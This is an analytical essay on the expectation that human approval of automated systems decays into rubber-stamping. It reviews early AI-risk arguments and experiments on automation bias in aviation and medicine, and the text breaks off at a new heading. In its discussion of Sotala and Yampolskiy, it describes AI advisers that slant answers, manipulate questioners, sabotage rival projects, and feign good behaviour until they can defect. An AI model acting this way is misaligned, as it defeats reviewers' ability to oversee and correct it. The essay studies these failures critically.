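# Why human-in-the-loop oversight was expected to decay into rubber-stamping

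## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Human-in-the-loop oversight means that an automated system may propose an action but may not carry it out until a person approves. Governments and companies have long relied on it to keep people in charge of systems that work faster than people do. Early writers on AI risk expected the approval step to remain but stop working as a check, so that the system would in effect make the decisions even though nobody had granted it that power.

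Poland's job centres are a small and fairly ordinary example of this concern. Between 2014 and 2019 they used a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three "profiles", which determined what help each person could apply for. A clerk interviewed the jobseeker and entered the answers. The program gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, added up the points and recommended a profile, but the clerk made the final decision. Many clerks nevertheless treated the recommendation as final, according to *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research. Clerks changed fewer than 4 percent of the recommended profiles.

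The clerks deferred to the program even though it had not impressed them. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), a civil-society report, records that 44 percent of job-centre staff in an official evaluation called it useless for their everyday work. If the program had instead been right ninety-nine times in a hundred, a clerk handling thirty cases a day would meet one wrong recommendation every three or four days, and checking the other hundred or so would change nothing. The claim is that over the months she will check less, that a heavier caseload will make her check even less, and that eventually she will sign whatever the program recommends. She keeps the right to refuse throughout, but her use of it stops depending on the case.

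### The terms

The clearest definitions of "in the loop" and "on the loop" come from the debate about weapons. *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 Human Rights Watch report on autonomous weapons, calls a robot a human-in-the-loop weapon if it can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself, while a person oversees it and can override it. If the person does nothing, an in-the-loop system waits and an on-the-loop system goes ahead. The Polish clerk was in the loop. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 was on the loop, because the car drove itself and her job was to watch and take over if needed.

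Some writers, including Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also use "human in the loop" for people who give a system feedback or label its data. The argument about rubber-stamping concerns only people whose approval the system needs before it acts.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and to ignore, or never look for, evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, who described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces commission errors, in which someone acts on the machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which someone misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

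*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that shows both omission and commission errors. In it, 120 medical students were each given nine simulated patients, with a list of drugs to prescribe for each patient. One drug on each list was dangerous for that patient. Depending on the scenario, the software flagged the dangerous drug, gave no alerts, or flagged a safe drug but not the dangerous one. With no alerts, students missed the dangerous drug in 49 percent of scenarios. Correct alerts cut that to 8 percent, and wrong ones raised it to 78 percent (omission errors). The false alarm also led students to leave out the safe drug in 64 percent of scenarios, against 7 percent for safe drugs when there were no alerts (commission errors). The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should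 always double-check them in the built-in drug reference.

Automation complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that the operator believes to be reliable. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which develops a questionnaire to measure how prone people are to it, finds broad agreement that complacency involves a person monitoring an automated system, doing so less often than they should, and performing worse as a result. The Tempe driver fits this description. She was watching a television show on her phone when the car hit the pedestrian, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS).

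Bias concerns what people do with an output and complacency concerns how closely they watch, but the two are hard to tell apart in practice, since either could lead to a missed drug. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, notes that researchers had usually studied them separately and proposes a single explanation for both, based on attention. It finds that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not cure it.

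Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision. Effective authority is actual control over what is decided, whoever holds that right. Clerks in some Polish job centres had formal authority to overrule a computer program but lacked effective authority because, the EDPS reports, local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes to the program's profile. When a person keeps formal authority while a system holds effective authority, the system has de facto autonomy. Critics feared this outcome with HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to score suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say on each suspect but frequently went along with the score.

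Rubber-stamping is giving approval without a review that could have led to refusal. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with what welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the differences. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that rewarded volume. Approvals can be correct and still be rubber-stamped, as when a clerk signs a hundred sound recommendations without reading them. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, calls this kind of review "ceremonial" and contrasts it with "substantive" review. Substantive review can become ceremonial through approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to approval requests as the requests accumulate. Mitchell and colleagues describe it among people who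 use AI agents, programs that carry out many steps on a user's behalf and occasionally stop to ask permission.

### What a low override rate shows

The override rate is the share of a system's outputs that the human reviewer rejects or changes. It is easy to count, and a low rate seems to show that reviewers, such as clerks who change fewer than 4 percent of profiles, are not really deciding.

A low override rate alone does not show rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer of a good system would also agree with nearly every recommendation. If a share *p* of recommendations is wrong and errors are independent, a perfect reviewer who sees *n* recommendations will find nothing to override with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With one error in a hundred and a hundred cases, that probability is 37 percent. When this happens, the reviewer's record is the same as that of someone who approved everything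 without checking.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that generative models build and test, makes a stronger claim, that an operator who never overrides a machine with a measured error rate above zero is not reviewing. This is nearly right, but only over many cases. At an error rate of one in a hundred, a perfect reviewer's chance of having made no overrides falls to 5 percent after about 300 cases. At one in a thousand, it takes about 3,000. Even then, the lack of overrides shows only that the reviewer catches no errors. She may be looking hard and missing them, as the medical students did about half the time with no software to mislead them.

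A high override rate doesn't prove good oversight either. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) makes this point and recommends reading the rates alongside reviews of individual cases. A reviewer who rejected every twentieth output at random would have a respectable-looking rate. In the Polish case, some clerks adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker wanted, and one way they did this was by choosing questionnaire answers that would produce it. The program then recommended the profile the clerk had in mind, and the record showed agreement. The 4 percent figure may therefore understate how much those clerks decided, and it doesn't measure how carefully anyone checked.

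Better evidence comes from the review itself. The crudest measure is time. If a file takes five minutes to read and the approval arrives after ten seconds, nobody has read it. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* therefore compares the time allowed for a decision with the time a competent reviewer needs. But people can use that time badly, so the evidence they consult also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study of 36 people overseeing an AI agent that wrote code. They were confident but missed defects that produced no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of generating evidence that could have exposed the fault. Even consulting the right evidence is not always enough, since Lyell and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which some people looked at everything they needed and still followed the wrong advice.

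The remaining measure is the share of known errors caught, which I think any serious test has to include. Testers plant errors they already know about among the cases and count how many the reviewer stops. This measures how well the review does its job, but it can mislead if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. A reviewer's own confidence is a poor substitute, based on the evidence from those 36 people.

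### Three claims that are often run together

"Humans in the loop become rubber stamps" can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for one to support another.

The most modest version of the claim is that people sometimes follow wrong advice. It concerns single decisions, so researchers can test it in one session by comparing how people do with and without the advice. The prescribing experiment did this and found a large effect. It was not designed to show a trend, and could not, because each student worked through nine scenarios in random order. A reviewer who approved the same fraction of errors every year for thirty years would be a flawed check but possibly a very useful one, since the reviewer would stop the rest.

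The claim that checking declines over time is different, and establishing it requires repeated measurements of reviewers at work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations whose AI agents deal with one another, describes such a decline as "oversight saturation". Repeated requests wear down scrutiny until review becomes reflexive, and over a longer period reviewers may lose the skill to judge the outputs. The decline can begin long before reviewers miss a failure, so a year without accidents is little evidence of how well they are checking.

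Neither of these is enough to show that control passes to the machine. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an overseer must have to reduce risk: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including the ability to keep paying attention), and the intention to do the job. A bored clerk has lost some of the attention and perhaps some of the knowledge, but she still has the power to change what happens. A scandal, a new manager or a strange enough case may lead her to start checking files properly again.

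A reviewer can also pay attention without having control. A clerk whose manager forbids overrides may read every file carefully and change nothing, because she has what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", a choice that makes no real difference. Evidence about whether or not a reviewer is attentive therefore cannot establish whether she has control.

People outside the loop can also step in. In Poland, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling law in 2018, and the government stopped using the program the following year. While it ran, the clerks who deferred to it were deferring to ministry officials, who had tuned the formula so that about 60 percent of the unemployed would land in the middle profile. Through the program, effective authority had moved from the job centre to the ministry.

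This seems to me the main weakness in any argument that goes straight from bureaucratic cases to AI. Control passes to the system itself only if the reviewer no longer makes a difference, nobody above or after her does either, and the system's makers did not settle its outputs in advance. The points table didn't meet the last condition, because its makers in Warsaw had settled its outputs when they wrote it. AI agents can meet it much more easily because, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, their developers build them to work without step-by-step instructions and cannot list everything they might do.

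### Why the claim mattered

Human approval was a standard answer to worries about AI when the early writers criticized it, and it still is. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra call human oversight "the safeguard every regime relies on". The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, although in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for many of them to December 2027. DiNapoli notes in *The End of the Loop* (2026) that US nuclear policy bars executive agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Commercial AI agents ask their users for permission as they work.

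If approval decays, these arrangements offer less protection than they appear to, and that false appearance also causes harm. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for cases in which a reviewer is present but cannot judge in practice, while the institution counts their presence as proof of control. The EDPS adds that organisations that expect a person to catch errors may test the system less thoroughly before using it. If they do, more errors reach a reviewer who is less likely to stop them.

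## How early writers on AI risk made the argument

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in a lecture in December 1959 that people could lose control of a machine while they could still interfere with it. Many people at the time dismissed such dangers because they assumed humans could always correct a machine they had built. In the printed version of the lecture, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he accepted that people might eventually understand any machine, but doubted that they would do so in time. He warned that their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

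One of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory that runs on a program for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt because he piles up a huge stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped the factory on any day of those six months, but he didn't know that he needed to. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but give him no sense of his own position, so he cannot stand up.

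The factory runs until somebody stops it, so its owner is on the loop. Requiring his approval for each batch would make the factory wait for him. The delays would be expensive unless he approved batches faster than he could think about them, and in that case Wiener's point about speed would apply to the approvals.

Wiener came closer to the rubber-stamping claim when he compared machines to slaves. He wrote that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He supposed that many clever Greek slaves in ancient Rome must have dominated the actions of less intelligent masters instead of obeying them. Such a master keeps formal authority under Roman law, while the slave has effective authority. Wiener gave no historical example and did not explain how a slave would gain this control.

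Forty years later, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought a related idea to a wide audience. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) quoted a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Joy had found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, until the decisions that keep society running are too complex for people to make. Nobody hands power to the machines, and the machines do not seize it, but people end up with "no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions", because turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning of this passage.

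Kaczynski considered only two possibilities, that people let machines make all their own decisions without oversight or that people keep control. He treated the drift towards dependence on machines as part of the first, so he did not consider cases where a person still signs every decision. He does explain that people might stop resisting without anyone forcing them, because each step towards dependence brings a real benefit.

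### An adviser in intensive care

Friedman and Kahn, in *Human agency and responsible computing* (1992, reprinted in Weckert's *Computer Ethics*, 2007), described how approval could turn into a formality. They studied how the design of software affects people's sense of responsibility. They argued that only a being with intentions can be morally responsible, and that computers of any kind then conceivable have none, so responsibility for what a computer does stays with people. Bad design can hide this from users by reducing them to a mechanical role in which they no longer feel accountable, or by making the computer look like a purposeful agent that can take the blame.

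Friedman and Kahn's main example was APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation). According to InformationWeek's *Can Critical Care Analytics Overcome Ethics Concerns?*, written by a former employee of the company that sold it, APACHE measured how ill adult intensive-care patients were and predicted outcomes such as death and length of stay. Friedman and Kahn discussed using it to decide when to withdraw life support, a use that developers had implemented but no hospital had yet adopted.

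They began with a "closed-loop" version, in which the program decides to end treatment and switches off the equipment itself. The program then looks like a purposeful decision maker, and the staff can distance themselves from the decision to end a life. At least some of APACHE's developers rejected this use. These developers wanted a consultation system, whose advice doctors could ignore, and wrote that "computer predictions should never dictate clinical decisions", because withdrawing treatment often depends on much more than physiological data.

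Friedman and Kahn asked readers to imagine how the use of APACHE, a consultation system that appears to leave the doctor in charge, would change over time. As APACHE keeps performing well, the staff who use it come to trust it. Its recommendations gain authority across the medical community, and acting on them somewhat automatically becomes normal practice. Disagreeing with APACHE then means disagreeing with the profession, which is hard even for an experienced physician. Friedman and Kahn concluded that the consultation system has by then in effect become a closed-loop system, even though nobody has changed the software or the rules.

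The doctor in this story may have enough time, read the file closely, decide that APACHE is wrong and still sign, because refusing would set her against her colleagues. Her position is much like that of the Polish clerks whose managers discouraged them from changing a profile, except that no manager has to discourage her. So a hospital could not fix the problem just by giving her more time.

Friedman and Kahn objected that people using APACHE would stop taking responsibility for ending a life, and this objection would hold even if every recommendation were sound. Their remedy was participatory design, in which future users help design the system. They cited a project in which nurses helped plan a hospital's computerised record-keeping, from the problems it should solve to the details of how it would work. Taking part might well make users feel more responsible for a system, but it would probably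 do less to reduce a whole profession's deference to it, since doctors who helped build an adviser have one more reason to trust it.

Friedman and Kahn's story is a forecast, and the step from trust to an inability to object is its least certain part. Doctors often disagree with one another, and a profession can make a habit of questioning its tools. Withdrawing life support is also a rare and grave decision that several staff and a family follow closely, so it is a poor model for the work of a clerk who handles thirty files a day. If oversight decayed even in life-support decisions, one could expect it to decay almost anywhere, but Friedman and Kahn had no observations showing that it would.

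### Robots that point out snipers

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen gave a military example in a 2012 article on arms control for robots. As summarized in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), some robots try to detect hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. To the extent that the soldiers have come to trust such a robot, they could be seen as carrying out its orders. Giving the robot its own gun would then only remove the formality of having a human pull the trigger.

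This case suggests a way to tell a check from a formality. The soldiers are a check if the robot, once armed, would shoot anyone they would have spared, such as a man at a window who a soldier could see was holding a camera tripod. This is true even if the soldiers would rarely hold fire. If the robot would shoot exactly the same people, the soldiers' part in the decision is a formality.

The case does not show which of these is true of real soldiers, because it depends on a condition about trust. Settling the question would require counting how often soldiers decline to fire at a position the robot has marked. The case does add pressures absent from the intensive-care ward. The soldier may have only seconds to decide, and he could die if he holds fire and the robot is right.

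### "Oracles will become authorities"

Kaj Sotala, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville brought these cases together in their survey of proposals for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. By AGI they meant systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks, including new ones. One proposal was the "Oracle AI", which would only answer questions. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had suggested that such a system could be safe if it were "just a calculator" with no goals of its own, leaving people as the ultimate decision makers.

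Sotala and Yampolskiy gave two replies. The first was that owners would be tempted to remove the human and let an Oracle act for itself, because a system that acts is more useful than one that waits. High-frequency trading programs, for example, already made decisions too fast for a person to approve. The second, under the heading "Oracles will become authorities", was that even people who were technically in the loop might lack "the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence, or confidence" to verify the Oracle's advice.

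Sotala and Yampolskiy did not explain the five items, but the differences between them matter. A reviewer may have plenty of time but no opportunity to check, because the only data she can see comes from the system. She may have the data but lack the motivation, if nobody rewards her for finding errors. She may lack the intelligence, if the advice is too complicated for her to follow. Their survey cites a warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that an Oracle might choose a plan beyond human comprehension.

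Confidence is the least obvious item, but a simple calculation shows why a sensible reviewer might lose it. Suppose that an adviser is wrong in 1 of every 1,000 yes-or-no cases, that a doctor judging alone is wrong in 50, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree in about 51 cases, and the doctor will be right in only about one of them. If she knows these figures and has nothing else to go on, she should defer to the adviser every time, but then she will never stop an error. To be useful, she needs some way to recognise the one case in which the adviser is wrong, even if her judgement is worse overall.

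Because the items in the list are joined by "or", any one of them is enough for the argument, which makes it hard to answer with a single reform. Hiring more reviewers gives each of them more time, but it will not help them understand a plan that is too complicated. Training may improve their understanding without improving their motivation. The list omits the power to refuse, because Sotala and Yampolskiy assumed that the reviewer had it and would fail to use it. Sterz and colleagues later included the power to change what happens among their conditions for effective oversight.

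The survey supports its argument with APACHE, the sniper robots, and a remark by Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky that bureaucrats follow procedures to the letter to avoid blame. It presents APACHE as a general source of medical advice and does not mention life support. It also leaves out why APACHE was hard to challenge, which was that doing so meant challenging the medical community. A reader who knows only the survey could easily think the case is about doctors who trust a computer too much, although the doctor Friedman and Kahn describe might not trust it at all.

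In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy also gave a reason to fear the advice itself, which Friedman and Kahn's argument had not required. A general AI with badly chosen goals might give advice that serves those goals. They described an Oracle that slants its present answers to get more computing power, so that it can answer more accurately in future. Another Oracle, built to answer as many questions as possible as fast as possible, might manipulate people into asking easy ones. They concluded that even a system that only gives advice must be designed not to give advice that conflicts with human values.

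They still listed Oracle AI among the more promising proposals for the medium term, and thought it safer than an AI that acts freely, so long as its owners kept it as a pure Oracle. They said it was not a full solution because owners could easily turn it into a free-acting system and would want to. In 2015, the argument about authority was only a supporting one.

The survey also covers a proposal by Yampolskiy that depends on the reviewer being able to check the AI's answers. He suggested limiting people to "safe questions", meaning ones that a human could answer without help from a superintelligence. For example, a researcher with two possible cancer treatments might ask the AI which to pursue first. In Yampolskiy's view, the AI only speeds things up, because the researcher could in principle have found the better treatment without it. The five-item list shows why "in principle" is not enough,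 since the AI chooses the treatment if the researcher is able to check but lacks the time or motivation.

### Confined but effectively in control

Sotala gave the idea a larger role in a 2016 blog post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*. He argued that there were several separate paths to disaster and that people would have to block all of them. This was a reply to critics who said the case for AI risk depended on a chain of unlikely events, such as an AI escaping, then growing powerful, then avoiding detection. Sotala applied his argument to "boxing", the proposal to keep an AI safe by confining it and restricting what it may do. He described three ways this could fail: the AI escapes, its owners release it, or it "remains contained, but ends up effectively in control anyway".

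The post repeats the five-item list and adds that the problem would be worst once the AI "had functioned for a while, and established a reputation as trustworthy". On this argument, a good record helps cause the decay, so human oversight weakens during the period when the AI looks safest. The next sentences of the post apply to AI in general what Friedman and Kahn had imagined happening with APACHE.

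A confined AI is useful only if it produces output, and confinement is safe only if people judge that output before acting on it. If they approve everything, the AI can affect the world through them almost as if it were free, even when the confinement itself has no flaws. Sotala therefore concluded that having ways to confine an AI would not be enough "even if we knew that those ways worked".

If escape, release and effective control each had a 10 percent chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A perfect box would prevent escape but leave a 19 percent chance of at least one of the other two. These figures are only illustrative, and the independence is doubtful. Sotala listed confidence in an AI's safety as one reason owners might release it, and the same confidence would lead reviewers to approve its advice. Routes that share a cause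 tend to occur together, which makes the chance of at least one lower than the formula suggests.

By 2018 the idea had a name, "confined but effectively in control". Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, which summarised a forthcoming book chapter, listed it among the ways an AI could gain autonomy. His example is an AI that officially only advises a corporation. Its advice has never been wrong, and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it. The case resembles the APACHE story, with fear of dismissal in place of the authority of the medical profession.

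In a longer scenario, titled "Is humanity feeling lucky?", Google begins to choose its product launches and strategies with guidance from such an adviser, a strategy AI, and grows more powerful as a result. The AI nudges the company into increasingly questionable actions, and by then society can no longer stop Google. The AI also writes hard-to-understand code that detects and quietly sabotages other organisations' AI projects. Eventually Google becomes the dominant world power.

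The scenario depends mainly on two details. First, the company is too strong for anyone outside to restrain, so it is beyond the reach of courts and governments that might otherwise correct a bad adviser, as the Constitutional Tribunal did in Poland. Second, the employees run code that they do not understand, which lets the AI act through software as well as give advice, so it is confined in name only. A company that refused to run code its engineers could not explain would block this part of the scenario, though it would still have to resist the nudges.

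Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* considers dangerous capabilities that could appear anywhere between narrow AI and full superintelligence. The scenario does not need an AI that surpasses people at everything, and one that is very good at corporate strategy might be enough.

### The argument as premises

These writers told stories and drew morals from them. Put together, their stories amount to the following argument:

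1. The system builds a good record, so reviewers come to expect its next output to be right.
2. It produces outputs in such numbers, or at such speed, that reviewers cannot examine each one properly.
3. A reviewer who overrides the system risks more than one who agrees with it.
4. Reviewers therefore approve whatever the system recommends, nobody else corrects it, and effective authority passes to the system.
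5. Some of what the system recommends would cause serious harm.

The conclusion is that a system needing human approval for every action can still cause the harm the approval was meant to prevent.

No single author made the whole argument. Friedman and Kahn argued that a system's good record leads people to hand it authority, and that overriding it then becomes socially difficult. Wiener pointed out that machines act faster than people, and Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that reviewers would lack time. Sotala added the fear of losing one's job. Writers on AI risk added the claim that serious harm could follow, which turned a worry about responsibility into one about catastrophe.

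A system's good record, the volume of its outputs and the risk of overriding it could each reduce checking, and together they should reduce it further. They do not all have to be present. The APACHE story involves few decisions, and the soldiers with the sniper robot risk more than their jobs. This part of the argument is fairly strong because evidence against one pressure would not rule out the others.

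It is much harder to show that authority passes to the AI, since checking less does not by itself hand over control. Someone who approves a slightly wrong drug dose may still refuse an instruction to poison the ward. Sotala's Google scenario also assumes that nobody outside the company can intervene, and a claim about AI in general would need to justify that assumption.

An adviser that has been right for years could still give disastrous advice, for three reasons. It may make rare errors with very large consequences, so a reviewer could learn nothing from a thousand good product launches about the one decision that matters. Conditions may also have changed since it earned its record. Sotala and Yampolskiy warned that an AI which has learned good behaviour through rewards may behave correctly in tests and still act unsafely in a different situation. Or the AI may deliberately give good advice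 until it is strong enough to stop cooperating, which Sotala discusses as the "treacherous turn". This possibility is the worst for a human reviewer, because the record that persuades her to stop checking would be part of the AI's plan.

The argument is much weaker without such a reason to expect harm. If the system decides better than its reviewers, their deference will improve results on average, as even Kaczynski's passage assumes. Friedman and Kahn's objection that nobody is taking responsibility for the decisions would still apply. It is a serious objection to a machine that decides when patients die, though it is not a prediction of catastrophe.

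Sotala's reply to his critics is also weaker than it looks here. Effective control is one of several routes to disaster, but it leads there only if approval decays, the other checks fail, and the advice is harmful. If each of these had a 50 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in eight. They are probably somewhat correlated, since an institution that stops checking its adviser may well stop auditing it too, and that would raise the figure.

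### From cases to experiments

Judging by their references and examples, none of the writers who made this argument drew on experiments about automation bias. Wiener reasoned from machines that played checkers, from fables and from the history of slavery. Kaczynski offered no evidence in his passage. Friedman and Kahn wrote before psychologists had named automation bias, and they presented the decay of APACHE's consultation role as a hypothetical, introducing it with the words "Let us imagine".

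Friedman and Kahn did describe one experiment that comes close. A researcher named Jenkins simulated a failure at a nuclear power plant and gave the operators an expert system to help them respond. Although the operators had learned its limitations beforehand, they expected it to know about failures in the cooling system without being told. That expectation could easily produce an omission error. But Friedman and Kahn used it to warn against software that seems human, and did not connect the experiment with APACHE.

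Sotala and Yampolskiy had less excuse for citing no experiments on automation bias, because their survey has 314 references and draws on psychology elsewhere. When they discussed how a powerful AI might treat humans, they cited studies of how power changes people's treatment of the weak. For the claim that people would defer to an Oracle, they relied on the cases, and Sotala's 2016 post cites the same ones.

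Experiments on automated aids entered the debate about human control through work on aviation and weapons. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and other psychologists studied how pilots and students used these aids. Mary Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot who became an engineering researcher, applied this work to military command and other settings where people must decide quickly. Her 2004 paper on automation bias in time-critical decision support examined systems that recommend an action and leave the final decision to an operator. She also described a "moral buffer", the sense of distance that a computer interface can give people from the actions they order.

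Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who campaigned against autonomous weapons, then used these findings in the debate over how much human control a weapon needs. He ranked forms of control by how much they leave to the person. He objected to the one in which a program selects the target and a human only has to approve the attack, because experiments had shown automation bias in operators in that position. Many governments were offering this human-in-the-loop arrangement as a safeguard. Campaigners against autonomous weapons thus had laboratory evidence for a doubt that writers on AI risk had reached through a thought experiment about a hospital. Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey did not cite Cummings's paper, which was ten years old when the survey appeared.

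## Whether people follow a machine that is wrong

The argument about rubber-stamping assumes that people accept bad advice they could have caught. Testing this requires a machine that is sometimes wrong and people who have a reliable way to check it. It also requires a second group who do the same work without the machine, since people make plenty of mistakes on their own.

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, ran such a test with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, and they published it in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the research, describes the method and results in detail.

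### A simulated flight with a faulty aid

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target, which took most of their attention. Meanwhile, they had to watch four gauges and a map, and press the correct button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on its route. The eight flights included 100 of these events.

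Half the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events in one corner of the screen and told them how to respond. It was wrong 12 times. It failed to announce six events, and it gave six instructions that the gauges or the map contradicted. Skitka's team had warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them the gauges and the map were always accurate. A student could catch a wrong instruction just by looking at another part of the same screen.

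Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. Both groups had the same gauges, map and joystick task, so the aid almost certainly caused the extra omission errors. Students with the aid also made commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65 percent). The other group received no instructions, so it has no comparable figure.

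Later writers have made the second result sound more extreme than it was. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that 39 of the 40 subjects committed commission errors, and explains that they "almost always followed" incorrect advice. The count is nearly right, since 38 of the 39 students with the aid in Skitka's breakdown made at least one commission error in six chances. But the explanation is wrong, because the group rejected a third of the bad instructions. Nine students followed all six, and ten followed two or fewer.

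The students followed the aid even though they underrated it. On average they guessed that it had given correct notice of about 81 percent of events, when the true figure was 94 percent. This fits poorly with the early writers' expectation that deference would grow out of a strong reputation. These students thought the aid was wrong almost one time in five and had a perfect instrument beside it, yet they still followed it most of the time. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. In an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka attributed much of the effect to people's liking for shortcuts.

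### Pilots and training

Like students earning course credit, professional pilots have followed a machine that was wrong. Aviation Today describes trials in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators that would confirm a real fire, but nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

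These pilots knew the correct rule and could state it when asked, so they would have scored as competent overseers on a questionnaire or exam. But they didn't apply the rule when the alert came. There was no comparison group without the alerting system, but the false message was the reason to shut down the engine, so it is hard to see what else could have led them to do it.

Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias, like complacency, affects experts as well as novices. They also concluded that it occurs in teams as well as individuals and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Skitka's second experiment fits this conclusion, though it gives some hope for training. She had 144 students fly the same simulator, alone or in pairs, after telling some that they could check the aid's instructions, telling others that they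 must, and teaching a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

Students in the third group, who had been taught about the bias, followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average. That was about a third fewer commission errors than among students told only that they could check, who followed 3.84. Students told that they must check followed 3.31, which was not reliably better than 3.84. None of the three kinds of preparation changed the number of omission errors.

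Working in pairs made no difference to either kind of error, yet organisations often respond to a failed check by requiring a second signature. The result doesn't settle whether a second reviewer helps, because Skitka gave each co-pilot 75 multiplication problems to solve during the flights, and the co-pilots were often distracted. But second reviewers in real offices usually have other work too.

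### Wrong readings in medicine

Much of the later evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals use many decision aids and researchers can often establish the right answer. Goddard and colleagues reviewed studies of automation bias in clinical decision support in 2012. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), they found that incorrect advice leads to commission errors, and that the size of the effect depends on how the system presents its advice and how much effort the user puts into checking it.

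Some of the largest effects come from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and put each one in a standard category of suspicion for cancer. Beside each image they saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

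Very experienced radiologists chose the right category for 82.3 percent of mammograms when the machine's suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 percent. Moderately experienced radiologists did hardly better than the inexperienced when the suggestion was wrong, at 24.8 percent. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group miscategorized most of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. These figures don't include a comparison with radiologists reading without suggestions. Some of the gap reflects the help that right suggestions gave, so wrong suggestions probably lowered accuracy by less than the full gap.

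Doctors also accept wrong readings that arise outside experiments, though less often. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10 percent led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs or blood thinners. Missing a quarter of the errors is a serious failure rate for a safeguard, but the doctors corrected the rest.

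*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a rate that looks much lower, mainly because of how it counts. Pathologists and other medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, they crossed an important 25 percent threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Dividing 38 by 560 gives an "automation bias rate" of about 7 percent. But the 560 include assessments in which nobody could have been misled, because the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. The chance that a wrong estimate would overturn a right one must therefore have been higher than 7 percent.

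### Doctors and language models

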